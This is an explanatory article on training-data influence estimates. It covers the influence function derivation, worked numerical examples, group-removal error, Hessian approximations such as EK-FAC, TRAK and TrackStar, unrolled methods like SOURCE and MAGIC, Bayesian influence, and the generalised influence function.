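# Uses of training-data influence estimates: improving models, curating datasets and explaining behaviour

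## What is a training-data influence estimate?

A training-data influence estimate is a number that predicts how a particular behaviour of a machine-learning model would change if a developer removed a training example, added one, or gave more weight to an existing one. The behaviour might be the error on a test image, or the probability that a language model gives to a particular answer. The best-known estimate, the influence function, comes from robust statistics, where Frank Hampel and others worked out in the 1970s how far a single observation could shift a fitted quantity. Koh and Liang (2017) applied the idea to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

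Researchers use these estimates in three ways. In model optimisation, they change a trained model or its training process, for instance by shifting the model's parameters to the values they would have had without certain data. In dataset curation, they change the data by removing, relabelling, reweighting or selecting examples according to their scores. In interpretability work, they change neither and treat the highest-scoring examples as an explanation of what the model did. These uses have different requirements. A curator who discards the worst tenth of a dataset needs only a roughly correct ranking, whereas someone who edits parameters also needs the size and direction of the change.

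### The leave-one-out effect

The most direct measure of a training example's influence is the leave-one-out effect, which is the difference between a model trained on all the data and one trained without that example. Comparing the two models requires a query (the test input or output under study) and a behaviour measure (the quantity whose change matters). A common measure is the loss on the query, a number that rises as the model's output gets worse.

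This is easy for one example and a small model, but impractical for every example in a large dataset, because each example needs its own training run. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) describes a language model with 8 billion parameters and a training set of 365 million text passages. A full set of leave-one-out effects for that model would take 365 million further training runs. Researchers can reduce the number of runs by training models on random subsets of the data and fitting a linear rule that predicts the behaviour based on which examples are present, but Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, note that an accurate rule may still take tens or even hundreds of thousands of trained models.

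### Deriving the influence function

The influence function replaces retraining with a derivative, taken with respect to an example's weight in the training objective. The weight is used because it can vary smoothly, while an example is either in the dataset or out of it, a choice that can't be differentiated.

Suppose there are n training examples, and write L(z, θ) for the loss on example z when the model has parameters θ. Training looks for the parameters θ₀ that minimise the average loss R(θ). Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, and let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise the new objective:

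R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At ε = 0 this is the original problem. At ε = −1/n the extra weight cancels z's share of the average, which is the same as removing z.

At a minimum the gradient, the vector of slopes in every parameter direction, is zero. So for any ε:

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

For small ε the new parameters lie close to the old ones. Call the difference Δ, and approximate both gradients by straight lines around θ₀. This step brings in the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how the training loss curves around the trained parameters:

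∇R(θ₀) + ε ∇L(z, θ₀) + [H + ε ∇²L(z, θ₀)] Δ ≈ 0

The first term is zero, because θ₀ minimises R. The term ε ∇²L(z, θ₀) Δ multiplies two small quantities, so the standard derivation drops it. What remains gives the change in the parameters:

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

The parameters therefore change at a rate of −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀) per unit of weight, where H⁻¹ is the inverse Hessian and ∇L(z, θ₀) is the example's gradient. Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in the parameters is (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀).

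Few people care about the parameters for their own sake. The chain rule carries the result over to any smooth behaviour measure f, such as the loss on a query:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

The gradient on the right measures how strongly the example pulls on the parameters, and examples that the model fits badly pull harder. The gradient on the left measures how much the query depends on each parameter. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian between them as accounting for the resistance of the other training points. A pull has more effect in directions where those points hardly constrain the model. Some authors define influence as the effect of adding weight to an example and others as the effect of removing it, so a positive score in one paper can correspond to a negative score in another.

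### A worked example with four numbers

A simple example is a model with one parameter, θ, fitted to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10. The loss on each data point x is ½(x − θ)². The total loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 4.

To estimate the effect of removing the 10, we start with the gradient of its loss at θ = 4, which is θ − x = −6. The loss on every data point has a second derivative of 1, so the average, H, is also 1. Extra weight on the 10 therefore moves θ at a rate of −1 × (−6) = 6 per unit of weight. Removing the 10 changes its weight by −1/4, so the predicted shift is −1.5 and the predicted mean is 2.5. The true mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the predicted shift is in the right direction but only three quarters of the true shift of −2.

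The missing quarter comes from the term that the derivation dropped. Removing the 10 leaves three points instead of four, which lowers the curvature of the objective from 1 to 3/4. Dividing by the corrected curvature gives a shift of −1.5 ÷ 3/4 = −2, and a mean of exactly 2. This corrected calculation is a Newton step, a standard optimisation method that approximates the loss with a parabola at the current point and moves to the parabola's minimum. The result is exact here because the loss is itself a parabola. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) proves that the Newton step's error depends only on third and higher derivatives, so it is zero for any quadratic loss.

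The behaviour measure can introduce a second error. Suppose the query is a new data point, 5, with the same loss. At θ = 4 the query loss is 0.5 and its slope is −1, so the influence function predicts a rise of 1.5 when the 10 is removed. Refitting moves θ to 2, where the query loss is 4.5, a rise of 4. Even with the exact shift of −2, a straight-line estimate from the slope would give a rise of only 2, because the query loss is curved.

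### Why the error grows with the size of the group

An influence-function estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members, so after one pass over the data a researcher can score any group with almost no further computation. But each member's score is calculated as if the rest of the group were still in the dataset, so the sum can be a poor estimate of the effect of removing the whole group. The four numbers show how large the error can be.

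| Removed | True new mean | Influence function | Rescaled influence function | Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 and 10 | 1.5 | 2.75 | 2.33 | 1.5 |
| 2, 3 and 10 | 1 | 3.25 | 3 | 1 |

With each further removal, the true mean falls while the influence function's prediction rises. The prediction rises because 2 and 3 lie below the mean of the full dataset, so removing either one from it raises the mean. Once the 10 is gone, removing the 3 lowers the mean. For this model, the true shift equals the predicted shift divided by the fraction of the data that remains. Removing one point out of a million leaves that fraction very close to 1, but removing three out of four makes the true shift four times the predicted one.

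Influence estimates are more accurate than this on real datasets, at least for simple models. Koh and colleagues trained logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on five datasets. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training points, most of them chosen to be alike in some way so that removing them would disturb the model. The predicted and actual effects of removal had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the predicted effects were often far off in size, and usually too small. The underestimate is worst when few similar points remain after the removal, because little data is then left to constrain the model. The high correlation is not guaranteed either, since the same paper constructs artificial data on which the influence function and the Newton step give effects of opposite sign.

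*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes a compromise, shown in the fourth column of the table, that takes the Newton step for each example separately and adds up the results. In models like logistic regression, this amounts to multiplying each example's ordinary score by 1/(1 − h), where h is the example's leverage, the share of the curvature that it supplies in its own direction. In the four-number case, every point has a leverage of 1/4, so the factor is 4/3, which turns −1.5 into −2. The correction is exact for a single point here but partial for groups, because it still ignores how the members interact.

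Leverage also explains why the standard estimate does worse in large models. In a linear model without regularisation (a penalty on large parameters), the leverages of all the examples add up to the number of parameters, so a model with one parameter and a million examples has negligible leverages. When there are nearly as many parameters as examples, a typical leverage approaches 1 and the missing factor becomes large. Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data from classifiers of images, emails and sounds. The rescaled scores closely tracked the refitted models, while ordinary influence functions typically fell short. The two methods agreed when examples greatly outnumbered parameters or when regularisation was strong.

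### What the derivation assumes, and how neural networks break it

Every step above relies on the shape of the training loss. The gradient must be zero at θ₀, so training must have reached a minimum. The Hessian must be invertible, and the reweighted objective must have a unique solution. Koh and Liang guarantee this by assuming that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, meaning roughly that it forms a single bowl, and that the trained parameters minimise it. The mean of four numbers and regularised logistic regression meet these conditions, but neural networks generally do not.

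A large network's loss has no unique minimum, because the network has more parameters than its data can determine and many settings fit equally well. If a model's output were the product of two parameters, 2 and 3 would fit exactly as well as 1 and 6, and no amount of data could separate them. Along such a flat direction the curvature is zero, so the Hessian has no inverse. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) explains that developers also usually stop training before it converges to a minimum, to save computation and avoid overfitting. The gradient there is not zero, and the loss may curve downwards in some directions, which makes the formula hard to interpret.

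The third difficulty is chance. Networks start from random parameters and see their data in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Retraining once without an example therefore mixes the example's effect with seed noise, the random variation between runs. Fixing the random seed does not fully solve this. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues point out that deleting even one example can shift the step at which every later example appears, and that training is chaotic enough for this shift to lead to quite different parameters. They argue that influence estimates should target the change in the whole distribution of models that training might produce.

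Researchers usually repair the Hessian by damping it, which means adding a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction. This works like a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters. Koh and Liang did this for a small image network that had not converged, and the predicted changes in loss for its 100 most influential examples correlated at 0.86 with the results of further training without them. However, λ is hard to choose, because too small a value can spoil the estimate and there is no obvious standard for tuning it. A second repair replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs and treats the outputs as linear in the parameters. This matrix has no negative curvature, so any positive damping makes it invertible. Estimates repaired in this way approximate a more local response, in which the model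 stays close to its current parameters and outputs, rather than plain leave-one-out retraining.

### How practical estimators avoid the full Hessian

Even a well-behaved Hessian would be too big to invert directly. It has one entry for every pair of parameters, or 64 quintillion entries for 8 billion parameters, and the computation needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width. The first way to reduce this work is to apply the inverse Hessian once, to the query's gradient, and then take the dot product of the result with each training gradient, instead of applying the inverse to every training gradient. The common estimators differ mainly in how they handle that single application.

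Gradient similarity, or GradSim, leaves out the Hessian and scores a training example by the dot product of its gradient and the query's gradient. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this score is the first-order effect of one extra training step on the example, with the identity matrix in place of the inverse Hessian. In the four-number model the Hessian is 1, so leaving it out makes no difference. In larger models the scores can be misleading. When Koh and Liang dropped the inverse Hessian from the influence calculation for a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image with the same label as the query scored as helpful, although many were harmful.

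TracIn computes the same dot product at several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and adds up the results, usually weighting each by the size of the training steps at that point. It requires those saved checkpoints, but it doesn't require a Hessian or assume that the model has reached a minimum of the loss. It describes the actual training run rather than a new solution to a reweighted problem.

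LiSSA keeps the Hessian but never computes the full matrix. Instead, it multiplies the Hessian by vectors, and each product takes about as much computation as a gradient. For a single number h between 0 and 1, the series 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + … adds up to 1/h. LiSSA applies the matrix version of this series to the query's gradient, using a small random sample of data at each step. The method can come close to the exact answer, but Grosse and colleagues note that it often needs thousands of steps, and most of that work must be repeated for each new query.

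K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) simplifies the matrix itself. It ignores interactions between layers and approximates each layer's block of the Gauss-Newton matrix by combining two much smaller matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries, while the two small matrices have about a million each. This approximation wrongly assumes that the inputs and gradients are statistically independent.

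EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version of K-FAC, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures how much the gradients vary along each one. Grosse and colleagues used it on language models with up to 52 billion parameters and found it about as accurate as LiSSA and far faster. The correction seems to matter a good deal. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested small networks that classified handwritten digits. They traced most of the loss in approximation quality to K-FAC's wrong values along those directions, and found that closer approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores.

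TRAK approximates the network as a logistic regression by treating the model's output as linear in the parameters near their trained values, so that each example's gradient serves as its input features. A random projection then compresses those gradients from millions or billions of entries to thousands while roughly preserving their dot products, which makes the matrix to invert small. Park and colleagues start from the Newton-step formula for logistic regression but drop its leverage correction because it made little difference in their experiments. They average over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, to reduce the noise from random seeds, and finally set the smallest scores to zero.

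TrackStar, the method in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, combines several of these techniques for pretraining data. According to *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), it rescales each entry of a gradient by its typical size, compresses the gradient with a random projection, corrects it with a small approximate Hessian, and scales the result to length one. The score is the dot product of two such vectors. Approximating the Hessian takes a single pass over the data, and the computation for the whole procedure grows in proportion to model size and dataset size. Scaling to length one keeps passages with unusually large gradients from dominating every list of results. It also limits scores to between −1 and 1, so a TrackStar score can rank passages for a query but, unlike the 2.5 in the four-number example, does not predict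 the size of any change.

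## In what ways have influence estimates been generalised?

Two estimators can rank the same training examples differently because one is less accurate or because they predict the results of different experiments. A gradient dot product predicts the effect of one more training step on an example, whereas the leave-one-out effect is the change from retraining without it, so the two can differ even when both are computed exactly. Most generalisations of the influence function change the hypothetical experiment, so a standard way of describing these experiments is useful.

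### Three choices behind every score

Li and colleagues define influence relative to a specification with three parts, S = (B, P, T). B is the behaviour measure, evaluated on a query q. P is the change to the data, such as removing example k or giving it more weight. T is the training process that follows the change, which can be anything from a single gradient step to full retraining. Together, P and T produce a new model with parameters θₖ. The influence of example k is the expected difference between that model's behaviour and the behaviour of the original model θ₀:

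I(q, k) = E[B(q; θₖ) − B(q; θ₀)]

The expectation E averages over any randomness in training. Li and colleagues describe the common estimators in these terms.

| Estimator | Behaviour measure | Change to the data | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity | Model's output on the query | Add an artificial loss for the example | One step |
| Gradient similarity | Query loss | Add weight to the example | One step |
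| Trajectory methods, such as TracIn | Query loss | Add weight to the example | Effects added up along the training run |
| Influence function | Query loss | Add an infinitesimal weight | Local re-optimisation |
| Leave-one-out | Any behaviour of the query | Remove the example | Retraining |

Feature similarity, in the first row, compares only the model's internal representations of two inputs and involves no training. Li and colleagues show that, for a linear output layer on fixed features, it still equals the effect of one gradient step on an artificial loss that rewards a higher output on the training example, whatever its label. The score therefore can't distinguish a correctly labelled example from a mislabelled copy. Nobody would pick it to predict retraining, yet it has a specification, so having a specification doesn't guarantee that a score is useful.

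For small changes, the gradient-based estimators share one formula:

influence ≈ −∇B(q; θ₀)ᵀ R ∇L(z, θ₀)

The matrix R converts the training example's gradient into a change in the parameters. For one step with learning rate η, R is η times the identity matrix, and for local re-optimisation it is the inverse Hessian. Many of the variants below amount to a different R. The generalised influence function (GIF) of Lyu and co-authors does too, because it lets only some of the parameters change.

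### What happens when one choice changes

To measure how much these choices matter, Li and colleagues trained a regularised logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. They chose this model because its loss has a single minimum, so they could calculate the reference effects accurately. Each run had 20,000 training images, and they ranked 1,000 of them for each of 1,000 queries. They then changed one part of the specification at a time and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

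| Part changed | Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Overlap in top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour measure | Query loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 100% |
| Behaviour measure | Query loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 93% |
| Behaviour measure | Query loss and logit | 0.408 | 79% |
| Data change | Removal and extra weight of 0.00001 | 0.980 | 94% |
| Data change | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 59% |
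| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.957 | 91% |
| Training process | One step and inverse Hessian | 0.043 | 38% |

Changing any of the three parts can reorder the examples, but not every change does. The soft margin (the correct answer's lead over all the other answers combined) gives exactly the same ranking as the loss, because each is a monotonic function of the other. The hard margin (the correct answer's lead over its strongest rival alone) and the logit (the correct answer's raw score) carry different information from the loss and rank the examples differently.

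Most strikingly, the last row shows that the ranking from one training step is almost unrelated to the ranking from the inverse Hessian. GradSim is based on the first and the standard influence function on the second, and researchers often treat them as low-compute and high-compute versions of the same score. However, the two rankings share 38% of their top examples, compared with about 5% expected by chance, so someone who inspects only the top of the list would see more agreement than τ suggests.

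Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs. One step and the inverse Hessian again gave nearly unrelated rankings, with a τ of 0.058. The rankings from removal and reweighting, which had agreed well in the linear model, now had a τ between −0.05 and 0.06. This may be because a network's loss has many minima, so re-optimisation can reach different ones.

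Approximation error is a separate matter, and measuring it requires a fixed specification. For one-step updates, the researchers compared the straight-line prediction with the result of the step, using step sizes from 0.01 to 1. When the behaviour measure was the loss or the hard margin, the two rankings agreed less as the steps grew. They remained similar for the logit, which is a linear function of this model's parameters. Inverse-Hessian scores also predicted the results of actual re-optimisation less accurately as the added weight grew.

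Better computation can reduce approximation error, but it can't remove a mismatch between specifications. For example, *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (Sun and Valaee, 2026) rewrites the influence function so that the computation it needs depends on the size of the dataset instead of the size of the model. This version works only for models that stay close to a linear approximation throughout training, and it doesn't change the specification.

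### What damping changes

A damped influence estimate describes a more local response than leave-one-out retraining does. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) divided the difference between the two into five parts.

Three of the five parts of the gap between influence estimates and retraining arise because the two methods calculate different things. Retraining usually starts from fresh parameters, while an influence function describes movement away from the trained ones, so a network with many minima can reach a different one when retrained. Damping penalises movement away from the trained parameters, which retraining does not. If the original training stopped early, retraining to convergence mixes the effect of removing an example with the effect of training for longer. The other two parts are errors from the straight-line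 approximation and from solving the Hessian equation inexactly. In tests on networks that classified images, reconstructed them or modelled text, the first three parts accounted for most of the gap.

The researchers then wrote down the problem that the damped estimate does approximate, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. It gives the parameters θ that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θ₀) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

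Here θ₀ denotes the parameters when training stopped, and ε = −1/n corresponds to removing z. The first term keeps the model's outputs on the training data close to what they were. It uses the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at the new output lies above the tangent to the loss at the old output. For the squared error ½(y − t)², where y is the output and t the correct answer, the divergence is ½(y − y₀)², with the old output y₀ replacing t. The last term keeps the parameters close to θ₀.

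When ε is zero, θ₀ is the exact solution, even if training never converged. A linear approximation around that point gives R = (G + λI)⁻¹, where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix and I is the identity matrix. This is the damped estimate that Grosse and colleagues used for language models.

Suppose that training in the four-number model (1, 2, 3 and 10) stopped at θ = 3, before reaching the mean of 4. Training to convergence without the 10 would end at 2, a shift of −1. This shift combines +1 from the extra training, which would have brought θ to 4 on all four numbers, with −2 from removing the 10. The proximal Bregman response, with λ = 0, leaves out the extra training and gives a shift of −2.33, which the influence function approximates as −1.75.

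Bae and colleagues tested influence estimates on five networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by deleting 20 random examples one at a time. The estimates' correlations with retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. Correlations were little better with retraining from the existing parameters (−0.28 to 0.51), but ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 with the proximal Bregman response.

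That agreement follows partly from the choice of target, because only the two true errors separate the estimate from its new target. It confirms that the calculation works, but not that the new target is right for a given use. The researchers argue that finding influential or mislabelled examples doesn't depend on matching retraining exactly, which seems reasonable. The argument is weaker for unlearning, where the usual standard is a model that never saw the data.

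The reinterpretation requires no more computation than a damped estimate, and it no longer requires that training reached a minimum or that the minimum is unique. It still requires a loss that is convex in the model's outputs, such as squared error or cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models.

### Following the training run

Unrolled methods differentiate the training run itself, so unlike local re-optimisation, they account for when the model saw an example and how long training continued afterwards. In plain gradient descent, each update starts from the previous parameters, so a small change at one step carries through every later step. A step with learning rate η and Hessian H multiplies the change by (I − ηH). The example's final effect is the parameter change it first caused, multiplied by the factors from all later steps. This calculation requires every intermediate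 state of the run, but it doesn't require a minimum or an invertible Hessian.

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, reduce the cost with a method called SOURCE. It divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each one. The effects of the K steps in a segment then add up to a simple formula. In a direction with curvature σ, the response is

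(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

The table below compares this with other responses for a segment of 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1. The second column adds up the steps without accounting for curvature, as TracIn does.

| Curvature σ | Steps added up | SOURCE | Damped inverse, λ = 0.1 | Undamped inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 100 |

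In the steep direction, training has had time to converge, so SOURCE agrees with the inverse Hessian. In the flattest direction, the undamped inverse predicts a movement of 100, although 100 small steps could produce only about 10. Damping with λ = 1/(ηK) removes most of this overestimate, so an ordinary damped influence function is roughly SOURCE with one segment. This also gives a principled value for λ. The differences in the table may also explain why one-step and inverse-Hessian rankings can be nearly unrelated, since the one-step method weights all directions equally while the inverse Hessian gives most of its weight to the flat ones.

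With several segments, SOURCE also tracks how later training erases earlier effects. Each later segment multiplies an earlier effect by e^(−ηKσ), which is close to 0 in steep directions and close to 1 in flat ones. SOURCE can therefore estimate how data from one stage of training affects the model after a second stage on different data, while an ordinary influence function cannot separate the stages.

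Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on models with up to 120 million parameters by removing random groups of examples, retraining, and comparing the actual and predicted rankings of the results. With a single trained model, SOURCE had higher rank correlations than TracIn, TRAK and EK-FAC influence functions across the standard tasks. Its advantage was clear for networks trained in two stages and for networks trained for only three epochs (passes over the data), where influence functions did worse than even TracIn. SOURCE takes as much compute per checkpoint as one EK-FAC influence function, and most of the experiments used six checkpoints. It also assumes that gradients and Hessians at different steps are statistically independent, which is only roughly true.

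In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculate the unrolled derivative exactly. They fix the initial parameters and the order of the data, so that each choice of data weights leads to exactly one model. Their algorithm works backwards through training, from the query's gradient to the weight of every example, recomputing most intermediate states to save memory. When they removed a random 1% of the data from an image classifier, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, while the other methods did no better than guessing.

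Achieving this accuracy takes three to five times as much compute per query as training the model. The training process must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights doesn't greatly alter the derivative, and many standard training recipes don't meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom found that starting from a model already trained for a few hundred steps often fixes this, but the scores then leave out the effect of the earliest data.

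Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can compute influence scores for a weighted combination of queries. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to estimate scores for a large set of queries with fewer passes. Its method, SPELL, was tested on 500 queries with 100 backward passes, each paired with an extra forward calculation. SPELL reached rank correlations of 0.45 for an image classifier and 0.55 for a fine-tuned language model, about half the 0.91 and 0.995 reached by running a separate MAGIC pass for every query.

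Long training runs are a bigger obstacle. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. For a model with 86 million parameters, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backwards through training. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.4% compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵², and 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Limiting the size of the derivative produced finite scores, but their rank correlations with retraining were only 0.17 and 0.22, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

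Shorter stretches of training worked much better. When Lee and colleagues scored only the data from windows of 100 steps on a model with 152 million parameters, the correlations ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. The high figures for MAGIC therefore don't carry over to a full pretraining run, even for a small language model.

They also found that a ranking from one run barely predicts the ranking from another. When they changed the seed, batch size or optimiser, the rankings of individual blocks of text had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. MAGIC is still accurate, because its estimates are for one particular run. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging over seeds would give an estimate for the training procedure as a whole. But with correlations this low, a stable average would probably require dozens of runs.

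### Replacing one model with many

Bayesian influence avoids the Hessian by considering a cloud of parameter settings around the trained model. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, give each setting θ a probability proportional to

exp(−Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) − (γ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²)

Settings with a low training loss are more probable, and γ controls how tightly the cloud surrounds the trained parameters θ₀. Extra weight on an example z makes the settings where z has a high loss less probable. If the behaviour measure f also tends to be high in those settings, its average falls. The rate of change is minus a covariance:

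Bayesian influence of z on f = −Cov(L(z, θ), f(θ))

In the four-number model with γ = 0, the cloud is a normal distribution with mean 4 and variance ¼. If the behaviour measure is the loss on a new point, 5, its covariance with the loss on the training example 10 is 1.53, so removing the 10 is predicted to raise the loss on the 5 by 1.53. The standard influence function gives 1.5. The extra 0.03 comes from the curvature of the two losses, which the standard estimate ignores. Kreer and colleagues show that, when the Hessian is invertible, the standard influence function is the leading term of the Bayesian one.

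The method samples the cloud using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes ordinary gradient steps, adds random noise to each one and pulls the parameters back towards θ₀. It records the losses on the training examples and queries at each sample, then calculates how these losses vary together across samples. The method works for any differentiable architecture, and one set of samples can give the influence of every token (a word or piece of a word) on every other.

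Each sample requires running the model on all the training examples and queries under study, but there are no large matrices to prepare beforehand. Kreer and colleagues therefore recommend the method for small sets of queries or token-level questions, and EK-FAC for large numbers of whole passages. They report that the method is as accurate as the best classical estimates in retraining tests. Its main weakness is that sampling with noisy gradient steps may not explore a network's loss properly. There is also no established way to choose γ, and changing γ changes the quantity being estimated.

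The cloud surrounds a single trained model, so it doesn't show what training with other seeds would produce. Mlodozeniec and colleagues' distributional attribution covers that variation because its target is the whole distribution of retrained models. Removing an example can change this distribution without changing the average loss. Suppose that every run gives a query loss of 1 when the example is present, and that without it half the runs give 0 and half give 2. The average loss is still 1, but the loss of any one run is much less predictable. A distributional estimate could instead use the variance of the loss, or the probability that it exceeds some limit, as the behaviour measure.

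This approach drops the assumption that each dataset leads to one definite model. Checking the approach directly takes a lot of compute, because a researcher must train many models on both the original and the altered data to compare the two spreads. Researchers must also choose the behaviour measure more carefully. The loss and the soft margin always rank examples the same way when each data change leads to a single model, but their averages over many models can rank them differently.

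### Losses that don't split by example

All the formulas so far assume that the training loss is a sum with a separate term for each example. Some losses instead compare examples with one another. For instance, a contrastive loss trains a model to place matching items closer together than mismatched ones, and a ranking loss scores each item against the others in a list. Removing one example then changes other examples' terms, so there is no single gradient ∇L(z, θ₀) to put into the formula.

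Versatile influence functions are designed for these cases. They compare the gradient of the full training objective F with the gradient of F₋z, the same objective without example z. The predicted change in the parameters is

Δ ≈ −H⁻¹ [∇F₋z(θ₀) − ∇F(θ₀)]

When the objective is an average of separate losses and the divisor n is left unchanged, the bracketed term equals −(1/n)∇L(z, θ₀) and the formula reduces to the standard one.

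For example, suppose θ estimates the average gap between pairs of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, with half the squared error as the loss for each pair. The six gaps are 1, 2, 9, 1, 8 and 7, so θ₀ is 4.67. Removing the 10 deletes three pairs and leaves gaps of 1, 2 and 1. At θ₀, the gradient of the full objective is 0, the gradient of the reduced objective is 10, and the Hessian is 6. The predicted shift is therefore −10/6, or −1.67, which gives a predicted average of 3.

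The true average is 1.33, so the predicted shift is only half the true one. The formula still uses the curvature from all six pairs when only three remain, much as the standard influence function did for the mean. It no longer requires separate losses, but it still assumes a minimum and an invertible Hessian. It also needs a new gradient of the reduced objective for every example, which can take a lot of computation when each gradient involves much of the dataset.

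## What does the generalised influence function do, and what was it shown to do?

The generalised influence function (GIF) uses local re-optimisation, as the influence function does, but allows only a chosen part of the network to change. *Deeper Understanding of Black-box Predictions via Generalized Influence Functions* (Lyu, Jang and colleagues, 2023) calls it "a foundational tool for optimizing models, conducting data analysis, and enhancing AI interpretability", claiming that one method could serve all three uses. An unrelated method for making networks forget parts of a graph, described in *GIF* (2023), has the same acronym.

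The standard influence function calculates a change for every parameter, including many that have little to do with the data in question. Lyu and colleagues conjecture that influence functions do badly in large networks because approximation errors in those parameters accumulate as the network grows, until the update damages the model. The missing leverage correction could also explain this decline, and the GIF experiments don't separate the two explanations.

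### Solving for some of the parameters

The derivation begins with the linear condition behind the standard influence function. Write g for the gradient of the loss on the examples that receive extra weight ε. The change in the parameters, Δ, should then satisfy

ε g + H Δ ≈ 0

GIF divides the parameters into a set J that may change and a remainder that stays fixed. The entries of Δ outside J are zero, so only the matching columns of the Hessian matter. Call those columns H_J and the remaining unknowns Δ_J:

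ε g + H_J Δ_J ≈ 0

There is still one equation for every parameter in the network, but only one unknown for every free parameter. If 5% of the parameters are free, there are twenty equations per unknown and usually no exact solution. GIF takes the least-squares solution, which makes the left-hand side as short a vector as possible:

Δ_J = −ε (H_JᵀH_J)⁻¹ H_Jᵀ g

If every parameter is free and the Hessian is invertible, this reduces to −ε H⁻¹ g, the standard influence function. Otherwise some of the gradient is left over, so the updated model is not quite at a minimum of the new objective. When removing data, GIF calculates the Hessian from the remaining data only, so it resembles a Newton step restricted to the set J.

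### A two-parameter example

There are two simpler ways to restrict an update. Projecting calculates the full influence function, then discards the entries for the fixed parameters. Freezing leaves the fixed parameters out of the calculation and solves the smaller problem.

Suppose a model has two parameters, its Hessian has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and one unit of extra weight (ε = 1) goes to an example with gradient (1, 0). If both parameters can change, the influence function gives a shift of (−1, 1). Now let only the first parameter change:

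- Projecting keeps the first entry of the full solution, which is −1.
- Freezing uses the first parameter's own gradient, 1, and its own curvature, 2, which gives −0.5.
- GIF uses the whole first column of the Hessian, (2, 1). Here H_JᵀH_J is 2² + 1² = 5 and H_Jᵀg is 2, so the shift is −0.4.

The table compares these shifts on three measures. The quadratic loss is the parabola-shaped approximation to the new objective, and the last column shows how far the parameters end up from the unrestricted solution.

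| Update | Shift in first parameter | Change in quadratic loss | Length of leftover gradient | Distance from (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Projecting | −1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Freezing | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| GIF | −0.4 | −0.24 | 0.45 | 1.17 |

Each method is best by one measure. Projecting ends closest to the unrestricted solution but does not lower the loss. Freezing reaches the lowest loss possible with the second parameter fixed. GIF leaves the smallest gradient because it accounts for how moving the first parameter also changes the slope along the second.

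In general, let d be the gap between the restricted and unrestricted updates. If the Hessian H is positive definite, projecting minimises dᵀd, freezing minimises dᵀHd, and GIF minimises dᵀH²d. Each extra factor of H gives more weight to steep directions and less to flat ones. Freezing and GIF give the same update when moving the free parameters doesn't change the slope along the fixed ones.

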